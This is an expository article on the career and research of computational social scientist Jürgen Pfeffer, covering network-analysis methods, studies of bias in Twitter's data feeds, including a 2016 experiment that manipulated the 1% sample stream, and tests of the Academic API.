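# Jürgen Pfeffer's career in computational social science, from Vienna to Carnegie Mellon and TU Munich

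## Training and early work in Vienna

Jürgen Pfeffer is a computer scientist who holds the Chair of Computational Social Science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He studied in Vienna, where he received his doctorate in 2010, then worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and has been a professor in Munich since 2016.

Computational social science is the study of social behaviour with large digital datasets and computer methods. To study how a rumour spreads, for example, a researcher can collect millions of messages that contain it and use a program to trace who passed it to whom, rather than ask a few hundred people where they heard it. The messages cover far more people than a questionnaire could, but people did not write them for research, and a company usually controls access to them. In much of his work, Pfeffer examines whether the data that platforms release can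 support claims about society, though his doctorate still relied on a questionnaire.

### Studies, jobs and doctorate

Pfeffer took both his degrees at the Vienna University of Technology. *Stimmungsmache mit Fake News und Social Bots* (2017), the slides of his talk on fake news and automated accounts, lists them as a BA in computer science and a doctorate in business informatics. Business informatics is the usual name in German-speaking countries for the study of information systems in organisations, a field between computer science and economics. His thesis was about how people talk to one another, and the title "Dr. rer. soc. oec." on the Technical University of Munich's page *Prof. Dr. rer. soc. oec. Jürgen Pfeffer* denotes a doctorate in the social and economic sciences.

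He also worked outside universities for about ten years. The Technical University of Munich's profile *Prof. Dr. Jürgen Pfeffer* lists his employers as non-governmental organisations, consulting firms and non-university research institutes. The university's current *Chair of Computational Social Science* page places this work after his computer science studies, while an older version places it before them. Pfeffer's slides do not date this period. Both versions of the page place it before his doctorate in 2010, and this practical experience may be why his thesis ends with marketing.

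In his thesis, *Struktur und Dynamik von Mensch-zu-Mensch Kommunikationsnetzwerken* (2010), or "Structure and dynamic of human-to-human communication networks", Pfeffer studied how information, opinions and messages spread when people pass them on in person. He used a survey of about 1,000 people and computer simulations.

The survey asked respondents about the people who mattered most to them. Network researchers call the respondent "ego", the people around the respondent "alters", and the ties among them an ego network. Pfeffer concentrated on the core network of the most important alters. He analysed the size of these core networks, how their members were connected and how the networks changed, and he compared social and demographic groups. He then combined the individual answers to show what a typical core network looked like in each group.

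A survey like this of a thousand respondents who do not know each other yields a thousand small, separate networks. Messages spread beyond these networks, so studying how they spread requires the whole network. Pfeffer therefore developed an algorithm that generates complete networks for simulation experiments, and examined how the ego networks from the survey relate to the generated whole. The simulation results hold for the generated networks, and they apply to real people only to the extent that the algorithm joins the ego networks realistically.

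Pfeffer also used an example of diffusion in a network to compare two simulation methods, system dynamics and agent-based modelling. In system dynamics, a modeller divides the population into groups, such as those who have heard a message and those who have not, and writes equations for how fast people move between them. The basic model treats everyone within a group as interchangeable, so it can't represent one person talking to two others while another talks to thirty. An agent-based model represents each person separately, with their own ties and a rule for when they pass a message on. It needs more assumptions and more computing time, but it can show whether the shape of the network matters, which was what Pfeffer wanted to know.

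In the last part he applied ideas from network analysis, epidemiology and diffusion research to marketing. He asked whether tight local clusters of acquaintances matter for spreading a message, whether "influentials", the people whom marketers credit with unusual sway over others, matter, and what share of the people in a network must be receptive before a message spreads. If the share of receptive people decides the outcome, a company that pays to find a few influentials wastes much of its money, because their indifferent acquaintances will not pass the message on.

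### Ties, centrality and missing data

The thesis is in social network analysis, the study of people or organisations as points joined by ties, such as friendships, phone calls, contracts or replies to messages. Researchers in this field record who is connected to whom and look for explanations in those connections, whereas an ordinary survey records each person's characteristics, such as age, income and opinions.

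Researchers often want to find out which points in a network matter most. They use a family of measures called centrality, which can give different answers. The simplest measure counts ties. In a chain of five people, A-B-C-D-E, where each person talks only to their immediate neighbours, B, C and D rank equally with two ties each, while A and E have one each.

Another measure, betweenness, counts how often a point lies on the shortest path between two others. In general, for a point *v*, one takes every pair of other points *s* and *t*, works out what fraction of the shortest paths between them runs through *v*, and adds up the fractions:

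*b*(*v*) = Σ *σ*(*s*, *t* | *v*) / *σ*(*s*, *t*)

Here *σ*(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest paths between *s* and *t*, and *σ*(*s*, *t* | *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. A pair with no path between them adds nothing. In a chain there is only one path between any two points, so every fraction is one or zero and the sum is a count of pairs. C lies between four pairs: A and D, A and E, B and D, and B and E. B lies between three, A and each of C, D and E, and D also has three by symmetry. C is now the most important person in the chain and the best place to stop a message from crossing the group.

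If C and D talk but the data omits the tie between them, the researcher sees a group of three, A-B-C, and a separate pair, D-E.

| Point | Ties, full data | Pairs it lies between, full data | Ties, C-D missing | Pairs it lies between, C-D missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C's betweenness falls from four to zero, from first place to joint last. B's falls from three to one, and B is now the most central person in the group. B's case is more troubling because both of B's ties are in the data, and the score is wrong because a tie between two other people is missing. In a simple count of ties, a missing tie affects only the figures for the two people it connects, but it can also distort other people's betweenness scores.

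It also matters which tie is lost. If A-B is missing instead of C-D, the researcher sees A alone and a chain B-C-D-E. C and D then each lie between two pairs, while B no longer lies between any. Both cases lose a quarter of the ties but produce different rankings, so a researcher who knows how much is missing still can't tell how wrong the result is. The chain is a harsh case because it has no alternative paths. In a denser network, other paths will often make up for a lost tie.

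In a questionnaire study, ties go missing because people forget to name someone or decline to answer. In studies of online platforms, they can also go missing because of the application programming interface (API), the channel through which a platform hands data to outside programs. The researcher's program sends a request in a fixed format, for example for all posts that contain a certain word, and the platform returns records in a fixed format. The platform decides how many records a program may fetch, how far back they go and, if it releases only a sample, how to draw it. If a researcher builds a network out of replies, and the reply that connects C with D is not among the records returned, the result is the faulty half of the table. A survey researcher at least knows how many people refused to take part, but a researcher using an API often has no such figure and could not tell from the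 faulty data that C was once in first place. Pfeffer studied this problem with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon.

### *Studying Social Networks*

Pfeffer's main contribution to teaching these methods is *Studying Social Networks* (2012), a textbook he wrote with Marina Hennig, Ulrik Brandes and Ines Mergel. Hennig and Mergel discussed the idea in April 2006, before Pfeffer's doctorate, at a conference of network researchers in Vancouver. They felt that existing books dealt with particular problems, theory or mathematical models, and that nobody had written a guide to carrying out an empirical study. Six researchers drew up the first outline. Pfeffer was not among them, but he joined Hennig, Mergel and Brandes in turning it into a book. In *Book announcement*, a post on GovLoop, a website for people who work in government, one of the co-authors credited Pfeffer with a leading role in publishing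 it.

Hennig and colleagues wrote *Studying Social Networks* for students, researchers and practitioners in any discipline. They expect readers to know the general principles of empirical research already or to learn them elsewhere, and they explain only what is different when the data are about relations. The University of Chicago Press's description recommends the book to people new to social research, which slightly overstates how well it suits them.

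They call an investigation a network study if its theory, its data or both focus on relationships between pairs. One of their opening examples is the sociologist Barry Wellman's 1979 work on whether people in cities lose their communities. Some sociologists held that urban life had destroyed community, others that neighbourhood and family solidarity had survived, and others that city dwellers were now free to choose their own company. Many had looked for the answer in local solidarity, assuming that people's close relationships are mostly with those who live nearby. Wellman proposed starting from the relationships themselves, wherever the people lived. A study of a single street would miss the community of a resident who has no friends there but a dozen across the city.

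The authors divide research on such a question into seven steps: formulating the question, a theory of the subject, hypotheses, research design, data collection, analysis, and interpretation and presentation. They leave theory and hypotheses to the reader's own field because they think no theory of networks could fit every subject. The chapters concentrate on the other steps.

The main design choice is between a complete network and an ego-centred one. A complete network records the ties among all members of a group, such as a firm's employees. For an ego-centred network, the researcher asks separate individuals about the people around them, as Pfeffer had done in the dissertation. Both methods can miss ties, because a complete network leaves out anyone beyond the boundary the researcher sets and an ego-centred network depends on whom respondents remember. Hennig and colleagues discuss boundaries,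 recall and data quality in the chapter on data, before the reader calculates anything.

The analysis chapter first describes a network mathematically as a graph, a set of points and the lines between them. It then covers single pairs, characteristics of whole networks, centrality, cohesive groups, the roles that people occupy and, finally, statistical models of how networks form. The next chapter, on visualisation, covers drawings of points and lines, matrices (tables with one cell for every pair) and ways of filtering a picture that is too crowded to read. Each chapter ends with exercises, and the authors urge readers to try the methods in one of the available software packages.

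The four came from different fields. Hennig was a professor of social network research and the sociology of the family in Mainz, Brandes was a professor of algorithmics in Konstanz, Mergel taught public administration and international affairs at Syracuse University, and Pfeffer came from business informatics. The book assigns no chapter to a single author, so one can only guess who contributed what. The debate over urban community is closest to Hennig's sociology, and the treatment of graphs and measures is closest to Brandes's work on network algorithms. One of the opening examples, on corporate networks, relates to Mergel's field, which deals with how organisations work. Another, on viral marketing, shares its subject with the last part of Pfeffer's thesis.

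Early in the book, Hennig and colleagues warn that "social networks do not exist as such but only as concepts." They are thinking partly of online platforms. When two users add each other as friends, the company's database stores a link with a clear technical meaning. Researchers have to infer the social network among the account holders from these links, and the inference may be wrong because people add strangers and leave out close relatives.

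The paper argues that when two networks have similar features, people readily speculate about a common cause, because they forget that a network is a simplified representation of something else. Nobody would conclude that life expectancy in eastern Austria and household income in a Berlin suburb were related just because both had a distribution with a single peak.

This adds a difficulty for platform research that better data access alone cannot remove. An API may omit ties that the platform's database contains, as in the chain with the lost link between C and D. But a researcher who obtained every record would still have to show what a link, a reply or a "like" indicates about the people behind it.

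The preface, dated July 2012, places Pfeffer in both Vienna and Pittsburgh. By then he was a postdoctoral associate at Kathleen Carley's centre at Carnegie Mellon. The authors thank Carley and one other person for guidance and support.

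## Carnegie Mellon: working with Kathleen Carley and testing Twitter's data

Pfeffer went to Carnegie Mellon as a postdoctoral fellow after his doctorate in 2010 and became an assistant research professor there in 2012. After he left for Munich, he kept a connection with the university as an adjunct professor at its Institute for Software Research, where he had worked, according to TU Wien's profile *Jürgen Pfeffer*.

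The institute was a department of the School of Computer Science, and its researchers studied software together with the people who make and use it. It had a PhD programme in "societal computing", whose director studied how programmers in different places work together, according to *Jim Herbsleb*, a profile from the Irish software research centre Lero. Pfeffer also worked on software, and the online bibliography *Jürgen Pfeffer* includes papers from 2015 and 2016 on call graphs, which are networks of a program's functions linked by the calls between them.

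### Carley's centre and the embassy attacks

Pfeffer was a postdoctoral associate at Kathleen Carley's Center for Computational Analysis of Social and Organizational Systems (CASOS). He and Carley wrote the article *Understanding Online Firestorms* (2014) with the marketing consultant Thomas Zorbach. In the acknowledgements, they describe the work as part of CASOS's research and thank the US Navy and Air Force for funding.

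Carley's best-known contribution is dynamic network analysis, the study of large networks that change over time and contain several kinds of points, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Related Faculty* page explains. A researcher studying a protest movement, for example, might link people to each other, to the towns they write from and to the topics they discuss, then compare one week with the next. CASOS's software for this, ORA, calculates centrality, draws networks and maps, and traces changes over time. Pfeffer co-wrote its 2012 user's guide with four others.

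Carley and Pfeffer used ORA in September 2012, when an attack on the US consulate in Benghazi, Libya, killed the American ambassador. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Arizona State University happened to be at the US military's European Command, teaching analysts to use their software, and they turned the attack into a class exercise. Carley, Pfeffer and colleagues report in *Near Real Time Assessment of Social Media Using Geo-Temporal Network Analytics* (2013) that the analysts had about three hours of training in TweetTracker, Arizona State's program for collecting tweets, and six in ORA. One round of analysis took about an hour. The team's longer version, *Embassies burning* (2014), also covers the attack on the embassy in Egypt.

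The researchers could judge whether the number of tweets was unusual because they had earlier data for comparison. TweetTracker had been collecting tweets about Libya since February 2011, and another program had gathered about 600,000 news articles on 18 countries since July 2010. Tweets about Egypt also rose in September 2012, but within the normal range for a country with continuing unrest. There had been very few tweets about Libya before 12 September, when there were 70,630, over 23% of all those collected since the beginning of May.

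The team next built a retweet network, in which a tie means that one user retweeted another. Of the six most retweeted accounts, four belonged to news agencies, one to a Reuters correspondent and one to a Libyan youth movement. This makes the data a poor guide to public opinion, and Carley and colleagues list the difficulty of separating public sentiment from news reporting as a limitation.

They also looked for *Innocence of Muslims*, a film that many news reports linked to the attack. It never appeared in more than 1.6% of a day's Libya tweets, and most of the mentions came after the attack. The authors found no evidence that the film was the main cause, and they list indications that the attack "may have been planned not spontaneous" among the analysts' results. The tweets are weak support for this, because they record what people who wrote about Libya were discussing, and the attackers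 may have had motives that hardly anyone on Twitter mentioned. Carley and colleagues warn readers not to use the data as guidance on what happened, and present the exercise as a demonstration of the tools. The demonstration is also limited, because the developers ran it themselves and did not compare their analysts with others who lacked the software.

TweetTracker used a free feed that Twitter capped. Carley and colleagues say the tweets it delivers are a representative sample, and sometimes a complete collection. They cite a study by four of them, but its results give much weaker support for that claim.

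### Comparing the filtered stream with the Firehose

In 2013 researchers had two main ways to get current tweets on a subject. The Firehose was Twitter's paid feed of every public tweet, and few universities could afford it. The filtered stream, which the papers call the Streaming API, was free. Researchers entered keywords, user names or the corners of a rectangle on the map, and Twitter sent matching tweets as they appeared. If the matches exceeded 1% of all tweets at that moment, Twitter sent only a sample of them and did not disclose how it chose the sample.

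In *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013), Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues ran the same query on Twitter's paid feed, the Firehose, and its free filtered stream from 14 December 2011 to 10 January 2012. The query consisted of hashtags about Syria, one user and a rectangle around the country. The Firehose returned 1,280,344 tweets and the filtered stream 528,592. On an average day, the free feed contained 43.5% of the tweets in the paid one. Coverage varied widely from day to day and tended to fall when the number of matching tweets rose, so researchers would lose the most tweets during important events.

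These figures do not fit Twitter's documented rule. Morstatter and colleagues put Twitter's total traffic at 400 million tweets a day in early 2013, so 1% would be 4 million. The Syria query matched only about 46,000 a day. Even if Twitter was much smaller in late 2011, the cap should hardly have affected such a query. They suggest that quiet holidays lowered the threshold, but a holiday lull cannot explain a gap this large. So the study is good evidence of how much data a research team could lose, but weaker evidence that Twitter's sampling caused the loss. The study also casts doubt on the Benghazi data. At 70,630 tweets in a day, that data was far below 1% of Twitter's traffic, but the Syria query was too, and it still lost more than half of its tweets.

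A small sample can be accurate if it is chosen at random, which is why pollsters can manage with a thousand people. To separate the effect of size from the effect of selection, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the Firehose for each day they tested, each the same size as that day's filtered stream. If the filtered stream did worse than these samples, its size could not be the reason.

They began with the ranking of hashtags by frequency, and compared rankings with Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two orderings agree. Suppose that the Firehose ranks three hashtags in the order #syria, #homs, #assad, while the sample has #homs, #syria, #assad. There are three pairs to check. Both lists put #syria above #assad and #homs above #assad, but they disagree about #syria and #homs. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed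 rankings give −1. Since hashtags often have equal counts, the authors used a version that allows for ties:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>F</sub>)(*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>S</sub>))

*C* is the number of pairs on which the lists agree, *D* is the number on which they disagree, *T*<sub>F</sub> is the number tied only in the Firehose, and *T*<sub>S</sub> is the number tied only in the filtered stream. If #syria and #homs had equal counts in the sample, tau would be 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82.

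Morstatter and colleagues calculated tau for five days with different levels of coverage, using lists of 10 to 1,000 hashtags. On long lists, the filtered stream did about as well as the random samples. On short lists it was unreliable, and for some it gave a negative tau. Random samples of the same size reproduced the top ten very well. A researcher who wanted to name the most popular hashtags of the day, a common use of such data, would have done better with a random sample.

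To identify the subjects of the tweets, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, so a topic about fighting in a city might give high probabilities to the city's name, "army" and "shelling". They extracted 100 topics from each feed and paired those that shared the most words. They then measured the distance between the topics in each pair with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure averages the two sets of word probabilities, calculates how far each set lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two results, which is zero if the topics are identical.

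The distances grew as coverage fell. On four of the five days, the filtered stream was significantly farther from the Firehose than the random samples were, with an average distance more than three standard deviations above the random samples' mean. The differences were modest in absolute terms. No pair of topics had a divergence above 0.15, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69 or 1, depending on the base of the logarithm.

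The third comparison concerned central users, where the problem of missing ties in the five-person chain recurs on a larger scale. The authors built a retweet network for each of the 28 days and one for the whole period, and counted how many of the Firehose's most central users were also among the most central in the filtered stream. They measured centrality by the number of people who retweeted a user, by betweenness, and by "potential reach", which is high for users who can reach many others in few steps.

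| Measure | Correct on an average day (range) | Correct over all 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Retweeted by most people, top 10 | 4.21 (0–9) | 4 |
| Retweeted by most people, top 100 | 53.4 (36–82) | 73 |
| Potential reach, top 100 | 59.2 (32–83) | 80 |
| Betweenness, top 100 | 54.8 (41–81) | 55 |

On at least one day, the filtered stream missed all ten of the most retweeted users. Morstatter and colleagues call it reasonable to find about half of the key players from one day's data and recommend collecting for longer. In their figures, longer collection improves the results for two of the measures in the top 100, but barely changes them for betweenness or for the ten most retweeted users. They did not repeat this test with random samples. Losing more than half of the tweets at random would also distort the network, so the errors in the table may come from the sample's size alone.

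Coverage was highest for geotagged tweets, which carry the sender's location. The filtered stream contained 16,739 of the Firehose's 18,579, or 90%. The authors attribute this to the rectangle in the query, because coverage fell to 39% when they removed tweets sent from inside it. A researcher who needs geotagged tweets from one region can therefore get nearly all of them by specifying a rectangle. But geotagged tweets made up 3.17% of the filtered stream and only 1.45% of the Firehose, so using the free stream to estimate how many people share their location would have given more than twice the true figure.

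The study covers one subject in one month, and the researchers wanted to repeat it with disasters, protests and elections. They would need more access to the Firehose to do that, as would anyone who wanted to check their own data this way.

### Checking for bias without the Firehose

A year later, in *When is it Biased?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014) proposed a free check. Twitter had another free feed, the sample stream, which took no query and delivered a supposedly random 1% of all tweets. If it was random, researchers could use it in place of the Firehose.

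Pfeffer and his colleagues tested this on four hours of tweets from 30 August 2013. They took the tweets containing "syria" from the sample stream and compared their hashtags with those of all 214,383 such tweets, which they got from a reseller. Tau was 0.99 for the top ten hashtags. It fell to 0.55 for the top 40, but random samples of the same size showed a similar decline, since rare hashtags are hard to rank from a small sample. A significance test also rejected the possibility that the two rankings were unrelated, but a moderately biased sample would pass that test too. The comparison with random samples is better evidence, though it covers only one keyword on one afternoon. Pfeffer later helped to show that outsiders could manipulate the sample stream.

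Researchers would lose too much relevant data if they replaced the filtered stream with the sample stream. If a tenth of all tweets match a query, the filtered stream delivers up to 1% of Twitter's traffic, all of it relevant. The sample stream also delivers 1%, but only a tenth of that is relevant. Morstatter and colleagues therefore kept the filtered stream as the main source and used the sample stream to find the hours when the filtered stream was unreliable.

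They did this for one hashtag at a time, first counting its tweets in each period in both feeds. To compare the shapes of the two series despite their different volumes, they subtracted each series' mean and divided by its standard deviation. They then resampled the sample stream's tweets 100 times, which is called bootstrapping, to see how much its curve might vary by chance. They called the filtered stream biased in any period where it lay more than three standard deviations from the resampled average. For #believemovie, a popular hashtag on 5 August 2013, the filtered stream understated a peak in the morning and exaggerated others later in the day.

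The check needs a popular hashtag, because there is nothing to compare when the sample stream is empty. Among the ten most common hashtags, the researchers found only four periods in which the filtered stream had tweets and the sample stream had none, but these gaps were more frequent further down the list. They argue that queries on rare hashtags seldom reach the 1% cap and so are usually unbiased. This is less convincing because the Syria query lost so much data while far below the cap.

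Morstatter and colleagues also tested whether a researcher's location affected the data. They ran 194 identical half-hour queries from the United States and Austria, and divided the number of tweets returned in both countries by the number returned in either. The average was 0.94, so researchers in Europe were not getting worse data. But if two teams in different countries run the same query and reach the same result, they have not ruled out bias, since both may have received nearly the same skewed sample.

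### Higher standards for social media studies

Pfeffer and Derek Ruths, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, made the sampling problem part of a wider argument in a two-page article in *Science*. *Social media for large studies of behavior* (Ruths and Pfeffer, 2014) compares social media research with opinion polling in 1948, when the *Chicago Tribune* relied on telephone surveys and wrongly announced that Thomas Dewey had beaten Harry Truman. Pollsters responded by improving their methods, and Ruths and Pfeffer wanted social media researchers to do the same.

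They mainly argue against the belief that a large enough dataset cancels out its own errors. Size reduces random error, but if young city dwellers are overrepresented among a platform's users, a sample of a hundred million users will be as unrepresentative as a sample of a thousand. Pfeffer understood the appeal of large datasets. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, he collected 25 million related tweets in two weeks, according to Spice's Carnegie Mellon press release on the article, *Using Social Media For Large Behavioral Studies Is Fast and Cheap*.

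Other errors come from the design of the platforms. Sociologists have long known that two people with a common friend tend to become friends. Platforms use this rule to suggest contacts, so a researcher who finds many triangles of mutual friends online may be measuring the effect of the suggestions. When one user retweets a message and a second user retweets it from the first, Twitter stores both as retweets of the original author. This removes the intermediary, which betweenness is meant to find. The 2013 comparison has the same problem, because even the Firehose could not show who had passed a tweet to whom.

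Ruths and Pfeffer also point to automated accounts and to celebrities whose staff write for them. They object that researchers often study a substitute group, such as Facebook users who name a certain university, without knowing how well it matches the university's actual students. They also warn that a researcher building a program to guess users' politics can try one clue after another until something works on the data at hand, perhaps by luck. Journals then publish the successes, and readers don't learn how many other attempts failed.

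Against all this they set a list of checks:

- measure the biases of the platform, of the available data and of any substitute group;
- remove automated accounts;
- correct for the biases, or test whether the findings survive them;
- repeat the study on another platform, or on the same one at a different time;
- compare a new method with existing ones on the same data;
- test new methods and claims on at least two datasets, one of which played no part in developing them.

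They also call on researchers to share their code and suggest that journals publish negative results.

Researchers can carry out the later items on their own, but the first is harder because it depends on companies that keep their sampling methods secret and may change them without notice. Some researchers have special access through ties to a platform, but Ruths and Pfeffer warn that these "embedded researchers" may be unable to reveal their data or how they corrected it. In a version for general readers, Pfeffer and Ruths (2014) disclosed that Ruths himself consulted for Facebook and that Pfeffer received money from the US Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation.

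The article does not estimate how many published findings are wrong, and it says the problems will not affect all studies equally. It has been influential, with 501 citations in the Scopus database.

### Online firestorms

While he was testing Twitter's data, Pfeffer returned to the question of his thesis, how messages spread from person to person. He, Zorbach and Carley studied online firestorms, which are sudden bursts of negative messages on social media against a person, company or group. They collected observations from recent cases and looked for explanations in existing social and economic theory.

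Several of their explanations concern network structure. Online, people have far more contacts than they could talk to in person, so a complaint can reach thousands at once. Many of these contacts also know each other, so a user may see the same complaint from five friends who all got it from one source, and conclude that everyone is angry. If the friends think alike, no one offers a different view. People are also influenced by what their contacts have already done, so each new participant makes it easier for the next to join.

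Other explanations concern the platforms and the press. Messages arrive too fast for careful discussion, and users can share, "like" or ignore a post but can't easily express partial agreement. Journalists look for stories on social media, and their reports send more people to the dispute.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the authors derived them from complaints that did become firestorms. Most online complaints never do, including many that circulate among like-minded friends. Finding out which factors matter would require comparing the two groups.

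Hemank Lamba, Momin Malik and Pfeffer studied a related question in *A Tempest in a Teacup?* (2015). They identified 80 firestorms from media reports and traced them in a random 10% sample of all tweets, a much larger feed than the free one. For the 20 biggest, they examined who mentioned whom before, during and after the firestorm. The mention networks before and after resembled each other more than either resembled the network during the firestorm, and they changed no more from before to after than those of randomly chosen users. The participants apparently interacted during the firestorm and then went back to their usual contacts.

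This counts against the idea that firestorms grow out of groups who already talk to each other, and it suggests that firestorms leave few lasting ties. It is weaker evidence against the explanation based on clusters of friends, because a user can read a complaint from five friends and join in without mentioning any of them, and a network of mentions would not show that influence.

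## The move to Munich and the search for complete platform data

Pfeffer became Professor of Computational Social Science and Big Data at the Bavarian School of Public Policy on 1 March 2016, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The school teaches political science. Its German name is Hochschule für Politik München, and its English name is now the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy. According to the school's own history, the Bavarian parliament founded it in 1950, at the suggestion of the American occupying power, to teach civil servants about democracy and the rule of law. It belonged for decades to Munich's other large university, the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, until the parliament moved it to TUM in December 2014.

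The parliament wanted the reformed school to study how technical progress, social change and politics affect one another, and created seven professorships for this. TUM's *Eugénia da Conceição-Heldt appointed as reform rector* lists the new professors. Most came from political science or philosophy, but one, Simon Hegelich, also used computer methods to study social media.

The seven also joined a new TUM department, the School of Governance, which opened in October 2016, while the Bavarian school remained a separate corporation, as TUM explained at the time. On 14 October 2021, the university merged the department with its education faculty and a research centre on technology in society to form the School of Social Sciences and Technology (TUM, 2021), where Pfeffer now holds his post. An older TUM page gives his rank on arrival as associate professor. The current page lists him as Full Professor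 of Computational Social Science, without "Big Data" in the title, but neither page dates the promotion.

### Manipulating the 1% sample

In 2014 Pfeffer and two colleagues evaluated Twitter's filtered stream by comparing it with the 1% sample stream, which works only if the sample is random. In *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (2018), Pfeffer, Katja Mayer and Fred Morstatter showed that the sample was not random and that an outsider could decide what went into it.

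Other researchers had already worked out how Twitter chose tweets for the sample. Each tweet received an ID number when it reached one of Twitter's servers, and the ID contained the arrival time to the millisecond. Twitter included a tweet if it arrived between milliseconds 657 and 666 of any second. Those ten milliseconds are 1% of a second, so the sample contained about 1% of all tweets. The rule is fair to people typing on their phones, because they cannot control the millisecond at which a tweet arrives.

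A computer program does have some control over when its tweets arrive. Twitter returned each tweet's ID, from which the program could read the arrival time and calculate the delay. If a tweet sent at millisecond 300 arrives at millisecond 450, the delay is 150 milliseconds, so the program should send the next one at millisecond 511 for it to arrive at 661, in the middle of the window.

Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter tried this in late October and early November 2016, just before the US presidential election. They set up 100 accounts and sent about 21,000 tweets from a single office computer. A random 1% sample would have contained about 210 of them, but Twitter's sample contained 15,207.

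In one test, the researchers sent 2,000 tweets with the hashtag #trump, and 1,222 got into the sample, quadrupling the hashtag's volume there. An analyst who took the sample for a random 1% would have multiplied by 100 and estimated about 120,000 additional tweets. The researchers had filled the tweets with randomly chosen positive words, and a standard program that measures emotion by counting such words gave the sampled #trump tweets a positive score ten times as high as before. With #imwithher, a hashtag used by Hillary Clinton's supporters, they varied the number of tweets over the day to imitate the rise and fall of a real topic.

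The team then looked for accounts that were already over-represented. Twitter allowed 2,400 tweets a day, so an account that used its full allowance should have had about 24 in the sample. Among the 1,000 accounts with the most sampled tweets in October and November 2016, they flagged those with at least 48 on seven or more days. They also checked whether an account's tweets bunched together at certain milliseconds. For this they took the account's tweets from a 10% sample, which covered milliseconds 657 to 756, sorted them into ten bins of ten milliseconds each, and calculated the normalised entropy:

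*η* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> / log<sub>2</sub> 10

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of tweets in bin *i*. If every bin holds a tenth of the tweets, *η* is 1. If the tweets are split evenly between two bins, it is about 0.30. Simulations with random arrival times gave values from 0.985 to 1, so anything lower counted as suspicious.

Five accounts seemed to be cheating deliberately, and all linked to clickbait websites. Another 39 belonged to companies or products. Their tweets arrived at ordinary times but in numbers far above Twitter's limit. On several days, one credit card company sent at least 10,000. The company and product accounts are weak evidence against the sample, because it may have shown their real share of the traffic. But they show that Twitter exempted some companies from its limit without telling researchers which ones.

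Eleven more accounts were bots that tweeted on a fixed schedule, such as one that posts the temperature at a weather station every ten minutes. Because such a bot tweets at regular intervals, its tweets arrive at roughly the same millisecond each time. If that millisecond lies in the window, the sample contains far too many of the bot's tweets; otherwise, it may contain none. The researchers ran a bot of this kind that sent 4,512 tweets, one every 42 seconds. None entered the sample, although a 1% sample should have included about 45. The sample can still amount to 1% of all tweets while misrepresenting which automated accounts are active.

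Pfeffer and Morstatter thus gave up the assumption behind their 2014 check. The check may still work for hashtags that only people use, since people's tweets arrive evenly across each second, and the team found no sign of large-scale deliberate tampering in the two months it examined. But a researcher would have to know in advance that no bots were involved, and the check was meant for people who knew little about their data.

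As a simple remedy, the authors proposed that Twitter draw a random number for each arriving tweet and keep the tweet with a probability of 1%. If several servers had to make the same choice independently, Twitter could scatter the ten milliseconds across the second and change them from time to time. It could also choose tweets by a code calculated from their text. This code would be hard to predict but might accidentally favour certain words or languages. The authors also wanted Twitter to mark accounts it exempted from the limit. They report no answer from the company. In *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022) wrote that Twitter had partly adapted its data streams in recent years, but did not say that it had changed this rule.

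The experiment is open to criticism because the team posted under campaign hashtags days before a bitter election and broke Twitter's rules on automation. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter answer that Twitter kept its sampling method secret, so they could test it only by intervening. They regarded the study as research without human subjects, and it did not fall under TUM's ethics commission. They used random text, deleted the tweets afterwards, and published the IDs so that others could remove them from their data. These steps protect later studies of the election, but a journalist who consulted the sample on the day would still have seen a burst of cheerful #trump tweets that the team had invented. The researchers stress how few tweets they needed, but their main finding is that a few tweets could greatly change the sample.

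### Testing the Academic API

Twitter's Academic API let researchers avoid both the sample and the filtered stream. Approved researchers could search the archive of public tweets back to 2006 for free and collect up to 10 million tweets a month. Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues wanted to know whether a search returned every matching tweet.

They started with a test whose correct result they knew. They sent 3,400 tweets containing the same random 42-character string from ten accounts, then searched for the string. The Academic API returned all 3,400 tweets.

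For a harder test, they reused data on the 20 big online firestorms that Pfeffer had studied with Hemank Lamba and Momin Malik. The old dataset, a 10% sample collected live from 2011 to 2014, had 165,267 tweets. In March 2022 the Academic API returned 799,033 tweets for the same searches, but these did not include 90,908 of the old ones. Pfeffer and colleagues requested each missing tweet by its ID and read the error messages. Of the missing tweets, 66,278 no longer existed and 24,209 belonged to users who had made them private. Only 421 were still public, so the search had missed about 0.6% of the old tweets it could have found. Twitter's expensive Premium API returned slightly fewer tweets, 774,485.

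The archive had a different weakness, which was that it kept shrinking. About 6% of tweets disappeared within a day and 11% within ten days. For tweets at least a month old, the authors estimated the share still available after *d* days as

*f*(*d*) = 0.46 + 0.40 e<sup>−0.0017*d*</sup>

By this formula, about two thirds of tweets are still available after a year and just under half after five. A researcher who compares tweets about two elections four years apart would therefore find fewer about the earlier one, even if people had written equally many about both. The formula also implies that 46% of tweets will never disappear, which holds only as long as nothing dramatic happens to the platform. The paper mentions a mass departure of users as something its data could not cover.

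A search made ten seconds after posting also missed about one in 30 of the tweets that the team found a day later. Most of the missing tweets had arrived in the first milliseconds of a second, and the team suspected that the archive needed a little longer to add them.

### Twenty-four hours of Twitter

In September 2022, while Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was pending, Pfeffer organised the collection of an entire day of tweets. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter et al., 2023) describes it as a joint effort by 80 scholars. They wanted to give other researchers figures to check their samples against, and to record the platform before it changed owners.

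The Academic API had no command for "all tweets", so the team wrote a query that matched every public tweet. A query could exclude a word only if it also specified something to include. The researchers therefore requested tweets in any of Twitter's 74 language codes, one of which stood for "undefined", and excluded a long random string that nobody would have written.

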